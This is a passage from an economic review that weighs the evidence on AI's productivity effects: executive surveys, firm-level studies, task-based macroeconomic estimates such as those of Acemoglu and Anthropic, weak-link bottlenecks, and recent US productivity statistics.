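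| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Executives in the four countries also expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8%. Each forecast is about one firm, and the forecasts can't all come true if several firms are counting on winning the same customers. About two thirds of the expected job reductions would come from hiring fewer people, so those most affected would be future applicants, whom neither survey could ask.

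### Perceived and implied gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025 and estimated AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker that year, and the answers averaged 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. The executives also estimated how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue implies a productivity gain of only 0.6%, rising to 1.8% in 2026.

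Summarizing the research in *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues say the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in revenue, along with quality improvements that don't yet show up in sales. They note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 were close to those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match shows only that executives expected the revenue to arrive. Staff may instead be producing more drafts and analyses that no customer pays for. Executives may also overestimate the gains from AI, as the developers in METR's first experiment did.

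The lower figure also relies on the executives' judgement of what AI did to revenue and employment, not on company accounts. The executives answered in broad bands, and Baslandze and colleagues counted "1 to 5%" as 3%, so an average of 0.6% could mean that one executive in five chose that band and the rest reported no change. The researchers got similar results when they converted the bands in other ways.

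They also added up the firms' employment forecasts, weighting them to represent the American economy. The total was about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment. The interval allows for chance differences in who answered, but not for effects between firms. A firm that lost customers to a rival with better AI would have no reason to attribute the resulting layoffs to its own AI, and firms that didn't exist yet couldn't answer. The true total could therefore be higher or lower.

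### European firms with 4% higher productivity

Studies that use company accounts don't depend on executives' impressions of AI's effects. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, without reducing employment in the short run. Workers at adopting firms also earned more. Medium and large firms gained the most.

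In a simple comparison, the benefits of good management might have looked like benefits of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the Americans' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI, since a European firm's management can't affect how many American firms do. But the matching took account of innovation and management, so firms with innovative, well-managed American counterparts would tend to have higher predicted adoption. If such firms are more productive on both continents for other reasons, the 4% estimate may still include some of that difference. The study also counted big data analytics as AI, so the estimate isn't for chatbots alone.

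Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment, software or other capital. TFP may therefore have risen by much less than 4%. In the American survey, capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the expected gain, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions. Revenue per worker doesn't subtract the cost of those subscriptions.

A survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries found no significant difference in average productivity between AI users and non-users. About 70% of firms used AI in December 2025, but only 7% used it significantly, according to *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues. Users were more likely than non-users to report rising productivity in information technology, communications and research.

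This doesn't contradict the 4% estimate, because the survey used a much cruder measure. It classified firms by whether turnover had done better than employment over the past three or six months. A firm whose productivity had jumped by 4% two years earlier and then stayed level would be classified the same as one that had never improved. The measure also excluded firms where both turnover and employment had risen, including any AI user that was hiring as it grew.

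### Better firms adopt first

In all these surveys, larger firms are more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues also found higher use at younger and more productive firms. These differences between firms can make AI look effective even if it has not raised productivity.

Firms that adopt AI can be more productive than those that don't even if AI has no effect on productivity. Suppose half of all firms produce 110 units of output per worker and the other half produce 90. If 80% of the stronger firms and 40% of the weaker ones adopt AI, adopters average about 103 and non-adopters 95, a difference of almost 9%.

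Following the same firms over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them. In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) followed Italian firms with at least 50 employees and found that labour productivity and profitability rose after firms adopted AI. Adopters employed more white-collar workers and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment. Only 11% of firms were using AI in 2024, and the survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI.

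Even this method can mislead if firms adopt AI when business is already improving. There is reason to suspect they do, because firms in the euro area survey that financed themselves from internal funds were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI. A company that has just had a good year has money to spend on new software, and its sales may keep growing whether or not the software works.

### Sales taken from rivals

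Even an accurate estimate of how AI affects the firms that adopt it may not apply to the whole economy. In a hypothetical market, ten equal firms each sell 100 a year. Five of them use AI to improve their marketing and take 2% of the other five's sales. With no change in staff, the adopters now sell 102 each and the others 98. Sales per worker are about 4% higher at the adopters than at the other firms because of AI, but the ten firms still sell 1,000 in total.

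If the other five then adopt AI and win their customers back, all ten sell 100 again. A study of the late adopters would find that their sales rose by 2% while those of the early adopters fell by 2%, and would again put the advantage from AI at 4%. Two sound studies would have found the same gain even though total sales never changed. If AI costs each firm 1 a year, every firm ends up worse off by that amount.

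Most real cases probably combine business stealing with some improvement, and quite different mixtures of the two can produce the same 4% gap between adopters and non-adopters.

| Sales each non-adopter loses | Gap between adopters and others | Change in total when half adopt | Change in total when all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | +2% | +4% |
| 1% | 4% | +1% | +2% |
| 2% | 4% | 0 | 0 |

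A firm's own accounts don't show which row it is in. Baslandze and colleagues give one reason to think business stealing matters. Among firms that invested in AI, those that considered reaching or serving customers an important reason to do so had implied productivity gains about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2025 than the others. But some of those customers may have bought nothing before, and better service is itself a benefit. Developing or improving products was associated with an equally large gain, and new products can benefit buyers even if they take sales from old ones.

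Firms respond to what their rivals do. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which some firms learned what share of similar firms in their country had invested in AI. About 80% of firms had guessed too low, and the average guess across the whole sample was 18 percentage points too low. Firms that received the information raised the share of investment they planned to devote to AI by nearly 2 percentage points. They may have feared losing customers or taken their rivals' investment as evidence that AI was useful.

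Comparing whole industries avoids part of the problem, since sales that one law firm takes from another cancel out in the industry's total. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI adoption have recently had faster productivity growth, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. This counts against the idea that firms' gains come entirely from their direct rivals. But Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that adopt new technology early may have been improving faster anyway. Some of the gains could also come from sales taken from other industries.

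Firms that don't adopt AI can also benefit when other firms do, for example by copying a rival's new product or buying cheaper supplies. Comparing adopters with non-adopters then understates the total gain.

### More revenue or more output

Most of these studies measure output in money, because quantities of different products can't be added together. Revenue per worker rises by 4% if each worker produces 4% more, but also if the firm raises its prices by 4% and sells the same amount. A price rise for an unchanged product only transfers money from customers to the firm. Ropele and Tagliabracci cite research in which firms that used AI to set prices grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Such firms could look more productive without producing anything more efficiently.

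Falling prices have the opposite effect. If a firm produces 10% more per worker and cuts its price by 6%, its revenue per worker rises by only 3.4%, and customers receive the rest of the gain.

The evidence on prices is mixed. Italian firms that use AI expect to raise their prices by less than other firms do, so revenue may understate their gains. In the euro area survey, firms that make significant use of AI expect their prices to rise over the following year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users do. Less intensive users' expectations don't differ significantly from those of non-users. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the heavy users might be passing on the cost of AI, selling better products or gaining power over prices. Only better products would mean that customers were getting more for their money.

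### When customers move to more productive firms

The ten firms gained nothing in total because they were all equally productive. If some produce more per worker than others, the total can rise by more than the average firm's gain.

In a hypothetical group of ten firms with 100 workers each, five strong firms produce 120 per worker and five weak firms produce 80, so average output is 100 per worker. The strong firms adopt AI and become 4% more productive, which raises their output to 124.8 per worker, while the weak firms stay at 80. The average firm's gain is 2%, but output per worker across all ten firms rises by 2.4% if nobody changes jobs. If customers also move to the strong firms and each weak firm loses ten workers to a strong one, output per worker across all ten rises by 4.6%, which is more than the 4% gain at the adopting firms.

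The move would still raise output per worker by 2% even if AI did nothing except win customers for the strong firms, because 50 people would have moved to firms where they produced more. The economy would gain through strong firms taking sales from rivals, but this depends on the workers following the customers. If those who lose their jobs at weak firms stay unemployed, output per worker still rises, but total output may fall.

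Reallocation between firms can contribute substantially to productivity growth. In research that teraallas cites, the growth of more productive American firms added 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2011 and 2019, and the closure of less productive ones added another 0.5. Together they accounted for nearly half of all productivity growth. Among comparable British firms, productivity growth over the same period was effectively zero. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they don't show whether AI has increased reallocation.

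Surveys of existing firms leave out firms that have closed and firms that open later, a limitation that Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge. New firms may be especially important for AI. In the euro area, firms founded around or after late 2022 were more likely to use AI intensively. A study that compares each firm before and after adoption can't include a firm that used AI from its first day.

### What executives tell investors

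Executives also discuss AI when they present results to investors on earnings calls. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed American firms between 2000 and 2025. The researchers searched for sentences about productivity, then used a language model to classify each by whether it concerned AI and whether it described the past, present or future.

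About 95% of the statements about AI and productivity concerned future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of other statements about productivity. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of all productivity statements mentioned AI. If these proportions held then, only about 3% of statements about past or present productivity mentioned AI.

Executives on these calls have an obvious reason to sound hopeful, and 95% of their statements about AI described productivity as increasing. Their companies have also spent money on AI, since firms that spoke positively about it increased investment faster. This spending is better evidence that executives believe in the gains than that the gains will come. A firm can also find spending on AI worthwhile because a rival has invested, even when the industry gains little overall.

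### When abundant output loses value

Serdar Ozkan, one of the researchers, has suggested another reason gains are hard to see. He told Fortune that as AI makes some things more abundant, they will probably become "less valuable". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, takes this to mean that real gains can disappear from the statistics because falling prices cancel the increase in output.

Gains that don't appear in sellers' revenue may have gone to buyers. In the copywriters' example, when the elasticity of demand was 1, doubling the number of articles halved the price. Each writer's revenue stayed at $1,000 a week, but clients gained $693 a week per writer.

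The writers' revenue doesn't reflect that gain, but national statistics may. Statisticians adjust revenue for changes in prices, so if their price index shows that articles now cost half as much, measured output doubles. The gain can disappear from the statistics if the index misses the fall in price, perhaps because it treats articles written with AI as a different product. It may also disappear if clients stop buying articles and write their own with a free tool.

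Clients gain less if the value of the articles is partly positional. If the articles are advertisements aimed at the same readers, each client values an article less because its rivals also have more of them, and the price could halve without making clients $693 better off. The writers' accounts would look the same whether or not the articles competed in this way. To tell the difference, researchers would need to measure what the articles were worth to clients and whether one client's articles reduced the value of another's.

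## Macroeconomic estimates built up from task-level gains

If a task accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the same output costs 0.5% less. Most forecasts of AI's effect on a whole economy are longer versions of this calculation. Economists take the savings measured in trials and multiply them by the share of work where those savings might apply. They can therefore make a forecast years before any gain appears in firms' accounts.

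### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 when this calculation is valid. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises TFP by

(the activity's sales ÷ GDP) × the productivity gain.

The formula can be applied without knowing where displaced workers go. Suppose a bakery can make the same bread with ten fewer hours of work. In an efficient economy, an hour of someone's work is worth its wage to any employer, so ten hours' wages measure what the bakers can add elsewhere, whether at a hospital or a building site.

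Firms' sales can add up to more than 100% of GDP, because some firms sell to other firms. Suppose a miller sells flour for $40 to a baker, who sells bread for $100, and nobody produces anything else. GDP is $100, but total sales are $140. If both become 1% more productive, the miller saves 40 cents, and the baker saves $1 by using less flour and less labour. TFP rises by 1.4%, more than the gain at either firm.

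The theorem requires the economy to be efficient, which rules out externalities, monopoly prices and displaced workers who can't find other jobs. It also requires the change to be small enough to leave the activity's share of sales roughly the same.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would raise American total factor productivity over ten years. He assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut their cost by about 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

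Each of those figures is itself the product of two others.

| Input | Value | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings from 2023 of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI will be worth its cost | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Average of 40% in a writing trial and 14% in customer support |
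| Labour's share of the tasks' costs | about 53% | The value implied by a 14.4% saving |

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's 2024 version and gives the last input as 57%, which would make the result 0.70%. The age of the evidence matters much more than this small difference. Both trials tested AI systems from early 2023 or before, and the 23% is based on a different technology and on prices at the time.

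AI can now do much longer tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025, when software sent tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, it succeeded at least half the time on those that would take a person up to about 3.5 hours. In conversations, where users can correct mistakes, Anthropic put the limit at about 19 hours. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that sample.

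Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the trials had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He lowered the estimate to less than 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. This adjustment is less convincing now that AI does many of the harder tasks.

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to each can greatly change the result. If AI affected three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 13.8% × 28.8%, or about 4% over ten years.

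### Other estimates on the same scale

Some forecasts are of TFP and others of labour productivity, which usually rises more. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, divides labour productivity growth into three parts: better-skilled workers, more capital per worker, and TFP. When TFP rises, firms find it worthwhile to buy more equipment, so capital per worker eventually rises too. Economists commonly allow for this by dividing the TFP gain by labour's share of income. With a share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.6% becomes a labour productivity gain of 1%.

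Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and estimated that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual TFP growth. They based a second estimate on earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points during America's computer boom around 2000, and they suggested that AI might raise it by similar amounts. But they chose two technologies that succeeded, so the comparison can't show whether AI will succeed too.

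Economists at the OECD estimated gains industry by industry. The abstract of their paper *Miracle or Myth?*, reproduced on the Japanese blog page *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. An earlier range for the United States, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025), was 0.3 to 0.7 points. Their latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and puts the gain at up to 0.9 points. Estimates vary by country because countries have different mixes of industries. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, but 0.2 to 0.8 points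 for countries such as Italy and Japan.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, used records of AI use rather than trials. Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI (1.4 hours on average) and how long it took with AI. The company applied the estimated time savings, which averaged 80%, to the whole American economy, assuming that everyone would adopt AI within ten years and that AI would not improve. On these assumptions, annual labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points and annual TFP growth by 1.08. The following January, Anthropic (2026) lowered the labour productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which Claude failed.

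Another recent estimate starts from investment trends in software, data and other intangible assets. According to the summary in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

The table shows extra growth in percentage points a year. Figures marked ≈ are converted from the other measure using a labour share of 60%.

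| Estimate | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | ≈ 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 | ≈ 1.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | ≈ 0.5–0.8 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | up to 0.9 | ≈ up to 1.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | ≈ 0.6–0.7 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Haskel and co-authors, United States | ≈ up to 0.6 | up to 1.0 |

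An extra 0.07 percentage points of annual productivity growth makes an economy 0.7% more productive after ten years than it would otherwise have been, while an extra 1.08 points makes it about 11% more productive.

### Where the differences come from

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because they raised the share of tasks exposed to AI from 20% to 60% (a factor of 3.0), the share of those tasks worth automating from 23% to 50% (2.2), and the labour saving from 27% to 40% (1.5).

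The 50% is the easiest to defend because it is based on computing costs continuing to fall by 22% a year, whereas the 23% is based on AI never getting cheaper. The 60% is more doubtful. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, not the tasks people do, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that a share of tasks was also a share of GDP. To reach 40%, they added a trial in which programmers did one exercise 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the exercise was too narrow. With the lowest and highest values they considered reasonable, the formula gives a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

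Anthropic's first TFP estimate is 16 times Acemoglu's. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) attributes almost all of this gap to how much faster AI makes each task. According to the paper, both estimates put AI's reach at 18 to 20% of work, weighted by pay, but Anthropic's data show people working 9 to 12 times as fast. These figures can't all be right, because on Anthropic's formula, speeding up 19% of work tenfold would add 4.4 points a year to labour productivity growth, not the 1.8 points Anthropic estimated. If AI typically cuts task time by 80%, an extra 1.8 points implies that it speeds up about 11% of work.

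| | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4.6% | about 11% | × 2.4 |
| Time saved on that work | 27% | 80% | × 3.0 |
| Formula for turning savings into output | proportional | logarithmic | × 2.0 |
| Labour's share | 53% | 60% | × 1.1 |

The choice of formula can double the estimate, even with the same assumptions about what AI can do. Suppose someone spends 10 of every 100 working hours on reports, and AI makes her five times as fast at writing them. If she writes the same number of reports, she saves 8 hours, or 8%. The logarithmic formula gives 10% × ln 5, or 16%. It assumes that she still spends 10 hours on reports, writes five times as many, and can use the extra reports to partly replace other work. Extra output might be that useful for computer programs, but few companies would benefit from five times as many invoices.

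The 80% saving is probably too high as well. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the output after the conversation ends. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and treating those conversations as typical of all work of the same kind is a fallacy of composition even before the savings are added up. Claude's estimates of task times were somewhat informative when Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the estimate for the whole economy depends heavily on which tasks are counted. It includes only those that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, and Adhikari reports that including rarer ones would raise it to about 5 points a year.

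Acemoglu's 27% is probably too low for current AI, but any figure that replaces it in the formula must also be a share of costs saved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. From this, it projects an average productivity boost of 175% over the decade, uses that figure in place of the 27%, and gets a gain of 19.9% for the whole economy. But 175% is an increase in output per hour, and the share of costs saved can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which saves 64% of the time on each task. With 64% in the formula, the gain for the whole economy falls to about 7%.

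### Steps that AI can't speed up

Hulten's theorem uses an activity's current share of sales, but that share can shrink as the activity gets cheaper. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each house. Suppose an inspector works 40 hours a week and spends two hours on each visit and two on each report.

| Time to write a report | Inspections a week | Increase over the row above | Share of the week spent writing |
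|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | | 50% |
| 1 hour | 13.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| 15 minutes | 17.8 | 11% | 11% |
| None | 20 | 12.5% | 0% |

Each doubling of writing speed adds less output than the one before, because writing takes up a smaller share of the week each time. If we kept writing's original weight of 50% throughout, three doublings would appear to raise output to 28 inspections a week, but the visits alone would take 56 hours.

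Wages rise even in jobs where productivity doesn't, because employers compete for workers with industries where it does. Nursing, for example, becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it. If half of all spending goes to industries whose productivity grows by 4% a year and half to industries where it doesn't grow, the average is 2%. If the fast-growing industries become so cheap that their share of spending falls to a quarter, the average drops to 1%. Filippucci and colleagues include this effect in their model and expect it to have little effect on AI's gains over the next ten years.

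Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give it a much larger role over longer periods. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI could do tasks worth a share s of GDP in unlimited amounts, their formula would multiply output by

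(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and describe the effects as remarkably small. However, the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, GDP would rise by 48% instead of 19%, with the same σ and no extra machines. Many office workers couldn't do the remaining jobs equally well, at least at first, so the actual gain might fall between the two figures.

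Their full model does let workers move, and it lets AI speed up research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In that version, though, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the slower version.

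The historical pace of automation is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950. Those answers imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Critics mostly accept this logic but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement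 to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when AI and robots will be able to do the remaining tasks. Evidence about tasks AI already does can't settle that.

### Gains that the calculation leaves out

Some activities take a larger share of spending as they get cheaper. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes by accounting for changes in sales shares. Using the average of the shares before and after the change gives a good approximation.

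Suppose a service accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it four times as productive, a log gain of 1.39. Hulten's theorem gives an aggregate gain of 2% × 1.39, or 2.8%. If people find enough new uses for the cheaper service to raise its share to 6%, the average share is 4% and the aggregate gain is 5.5%. If its share instead falls to 1%, the aggregate gain is only 2.1%. Surveys and trials of today's tasks can't show which will happen.

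New products are even harder to include. A product that nobody has invented yet has no sales, so its weight in the theorem is zero. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, argue that generative AI is probably a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Their examples include agents that handle medical paperwork and software that lets robots use AI models. They consider the evidence suggestive, which seems fair because a list of new products doesn't show how much they add to output.

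AI may also speed up research. Savings on existing tasks raise productivity once, whereas faster research can raise it every year. If better research added 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, the total gain would exceed Acemoglu's 0.66% within seven years and reach about 5% after fifty. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for making broad claims about AI's economic impact after excluding the most important ways AI could affect the economy. It argues that even a moderate shift towards research that uses a lot of computing power could double productivity growth.

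The exclusion is easier to justify in a ten-year forecast than in a judgement about AI's eventual importance, because discoveries take time to become products. Research has weak links too. AI can suggest millions of new materials, as Aghion and Bunel point out, but laboratories still have to test them. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

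### Costs that the calculation leaves out

Studies of firms hold the market roughly fixed, so they miss the effects of AI spreading through the whole economy. Estimates built up from tasks include that spread, but they usually assume that one person's saving leaves no one else worse off.

American executives expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 2.3% over three years, or nearly 0.8% a year, which is well within the range of 0.4 to 1.3 points that SUERF gives for the United States. Both figures could still be wrong, because neither would necessarily be lower if AI made job applications less informative or scientific papers harder to trust. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that such losses are small.

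In the earlier example of consultants who switch to much worse AI-written reports, a task-based estimate that assumed equal quality would show a saving of $55 per report, although consultants and clients together are $25 worse off. The trials that supply the inputs often do measure quality, but usually by having graders read each piece of work. Graders can detect a worse report this way, but not a fall in readers' trust in all reports.

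The calculation can miss unemployment in another way, because TFP counts only inputs in use. A displaced worker who stays unemployed doesn't necessarily lower TFP. In the models where automation leads to a shortage of customers, TFP can rise while GDP falls.

AI could also do direct harm. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can be enough to cause a disaster. A criminal with an AI that is very good at programming could attack the financial system long before AI can do most other work. An estimate based on time savings doesn't subtract the expected losses from such attacks.

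Acemoglu is an exception because he explicitly adjusts for harmful products, such as systems designed to manipulate people online. He bases the adjustment on the experiment with students who used TikTok or Instagram. Averaged across the two apps, students wanted $53 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $19 for everyone to quit. If a product adds $53 to GDP but leaves users $19 worse off, each dollar it adds lowers welfare by 36 cents. Harmful AI products that raised GDP by 2% would then lower welfare by 0.72%, slightly more than the 0.66% that Acemoglu expects AI to add to TFP.

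This is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that harmful AI products will add 2% to GDP, and students' feelings about two social media apps may be a poor guide to how much harm such products would do. The $53 is also the compensation users would want for giving up a free app, not the app's contribution to GDP. The adjustment covers only harmful new products, so a cover letter that AI has made easier to write but useless to employers would still count as a gain.

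## What national productivity statistics show

In national productivity statistics, sales that one firm took from another cancel out, and the effects of bottlenecks are already included.

In the latest US figures, output per hour outside farming rose at a strong annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from 3.6%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Growth over the whole year, which is a steadier guide, was 2.4%, up from a first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But manufacturing productivity fell at a rate of 0.5% in the quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026).

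In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, the economist Chad Syverson found that labour productivity had grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster pace lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up 7% higher than otherwise. That gain would be substantial, but smaller than the one from 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

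### How output per hour can rise without better technology

The three sources of labour productivity growth add up as follows:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + effect of a more skilled workforce + growth in TFP.

In 2025, American businesses used 2.3% more capital per hour of work. Capital makes up about 40% of their costs, so this increase accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth in output per hour. Changes in the age and education of the workforce account for another 0.4 points, which leaves about 0.8 for total factor productivity (TFP), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.) In 2024, TFP contributed 1.5 points.

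The Bureau's industry figures, published in November 2026, are less encouraging. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted increases in 13 of 21. The count gives small and large industries equal weight, so national TFP could still have risen in 2025. But it provides no evidence that a technology was making most industries more efficient at once.

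TFP can rise for reasons unrelated to technology. If a café's three staff serve 60 customers an hour instead of 50 only because more people came in, its labour productivity and TFP both go up. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) therefore includes a second series, which subtracts an estimate of how intensively firms are using their workers and machines. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, ordinary TFP grew by 1.1%, but the adjusted series fell by 0.4%. Over the four quarters ending one quarter earlier, the adjusted series had grown by 0.07%, a figure cited in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

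The adjusted series went from growing at an annual rate of 2.4% to shrinking at 2.2% within a year, which is much faster than technology changes. Nobody can observe effort directly, either, so the fall doesn't mean that American firms lost know-how. Averages over several years are more useful, and Li (2026) gives some for the San Francisco Fed's data in *SF FedViews*.

| Average annual growth, United States | Earlier period | Recent period |
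|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (Syverson) | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (from mid-2022) |
| Labour productivity (Li) | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) |
| TFP (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 0.6% (2007–2019) | 1.0% (2019–2025) |
| TFP adjusted for intensity of use (Li) | 0.5% (2005–2022) | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) |

On Li's figures, labour productivity growth has increased by one percentage point and adjusted TFP growth by only 0.2 points. Most of the difference comes from extra capital and more intensive use of what firms already had. The weak TFP growth suggests that the country achieved the gain mostly by investing more. It doesn't prove that AI has added little to output per hour, because some of the extra capital may well be AI equipment and software.

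### Tests of whether AI is the cause

The timing counts against AI as the original cause. Productivity growth began to rise in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still small. Syverson points out that unusually many Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses, which could also have raised productivity. AI may since have replaced the original cause as the source of faster growth.

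If AI has raised national productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to that growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Sectors that use more AI tended to have larger increases, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened the link because it uses little AI but its contribution rose a great deal. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and less likely to be due to chance. Syverson calls excluding retail risky, and rightly so, because removing the point that fits worst will strengthen almost any pattern.

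In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed analysis, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) used more detailed industries and data up to mid-2025. They ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth. The lowest-ranked industries, which together produce about 64% of the economy's output, added nothing on balance, so the net gain came from the industries that produce the other 36%. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most.

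Industries where more firms used AI also had faster productivity growth, by about two percentage points a year for every extra ten points of adoption. AI can't plausibly explain all of that. If the adopters were of average size, their productivity would have to be growing 20 points a year faster than other firms', whereas the study of European firms estimated the total gain from adoption at 4%. A better test is whether an industry's contribution has increased since the 2010s, because this allows for industries that were already improving quickly. AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much contributions changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers used less AI.

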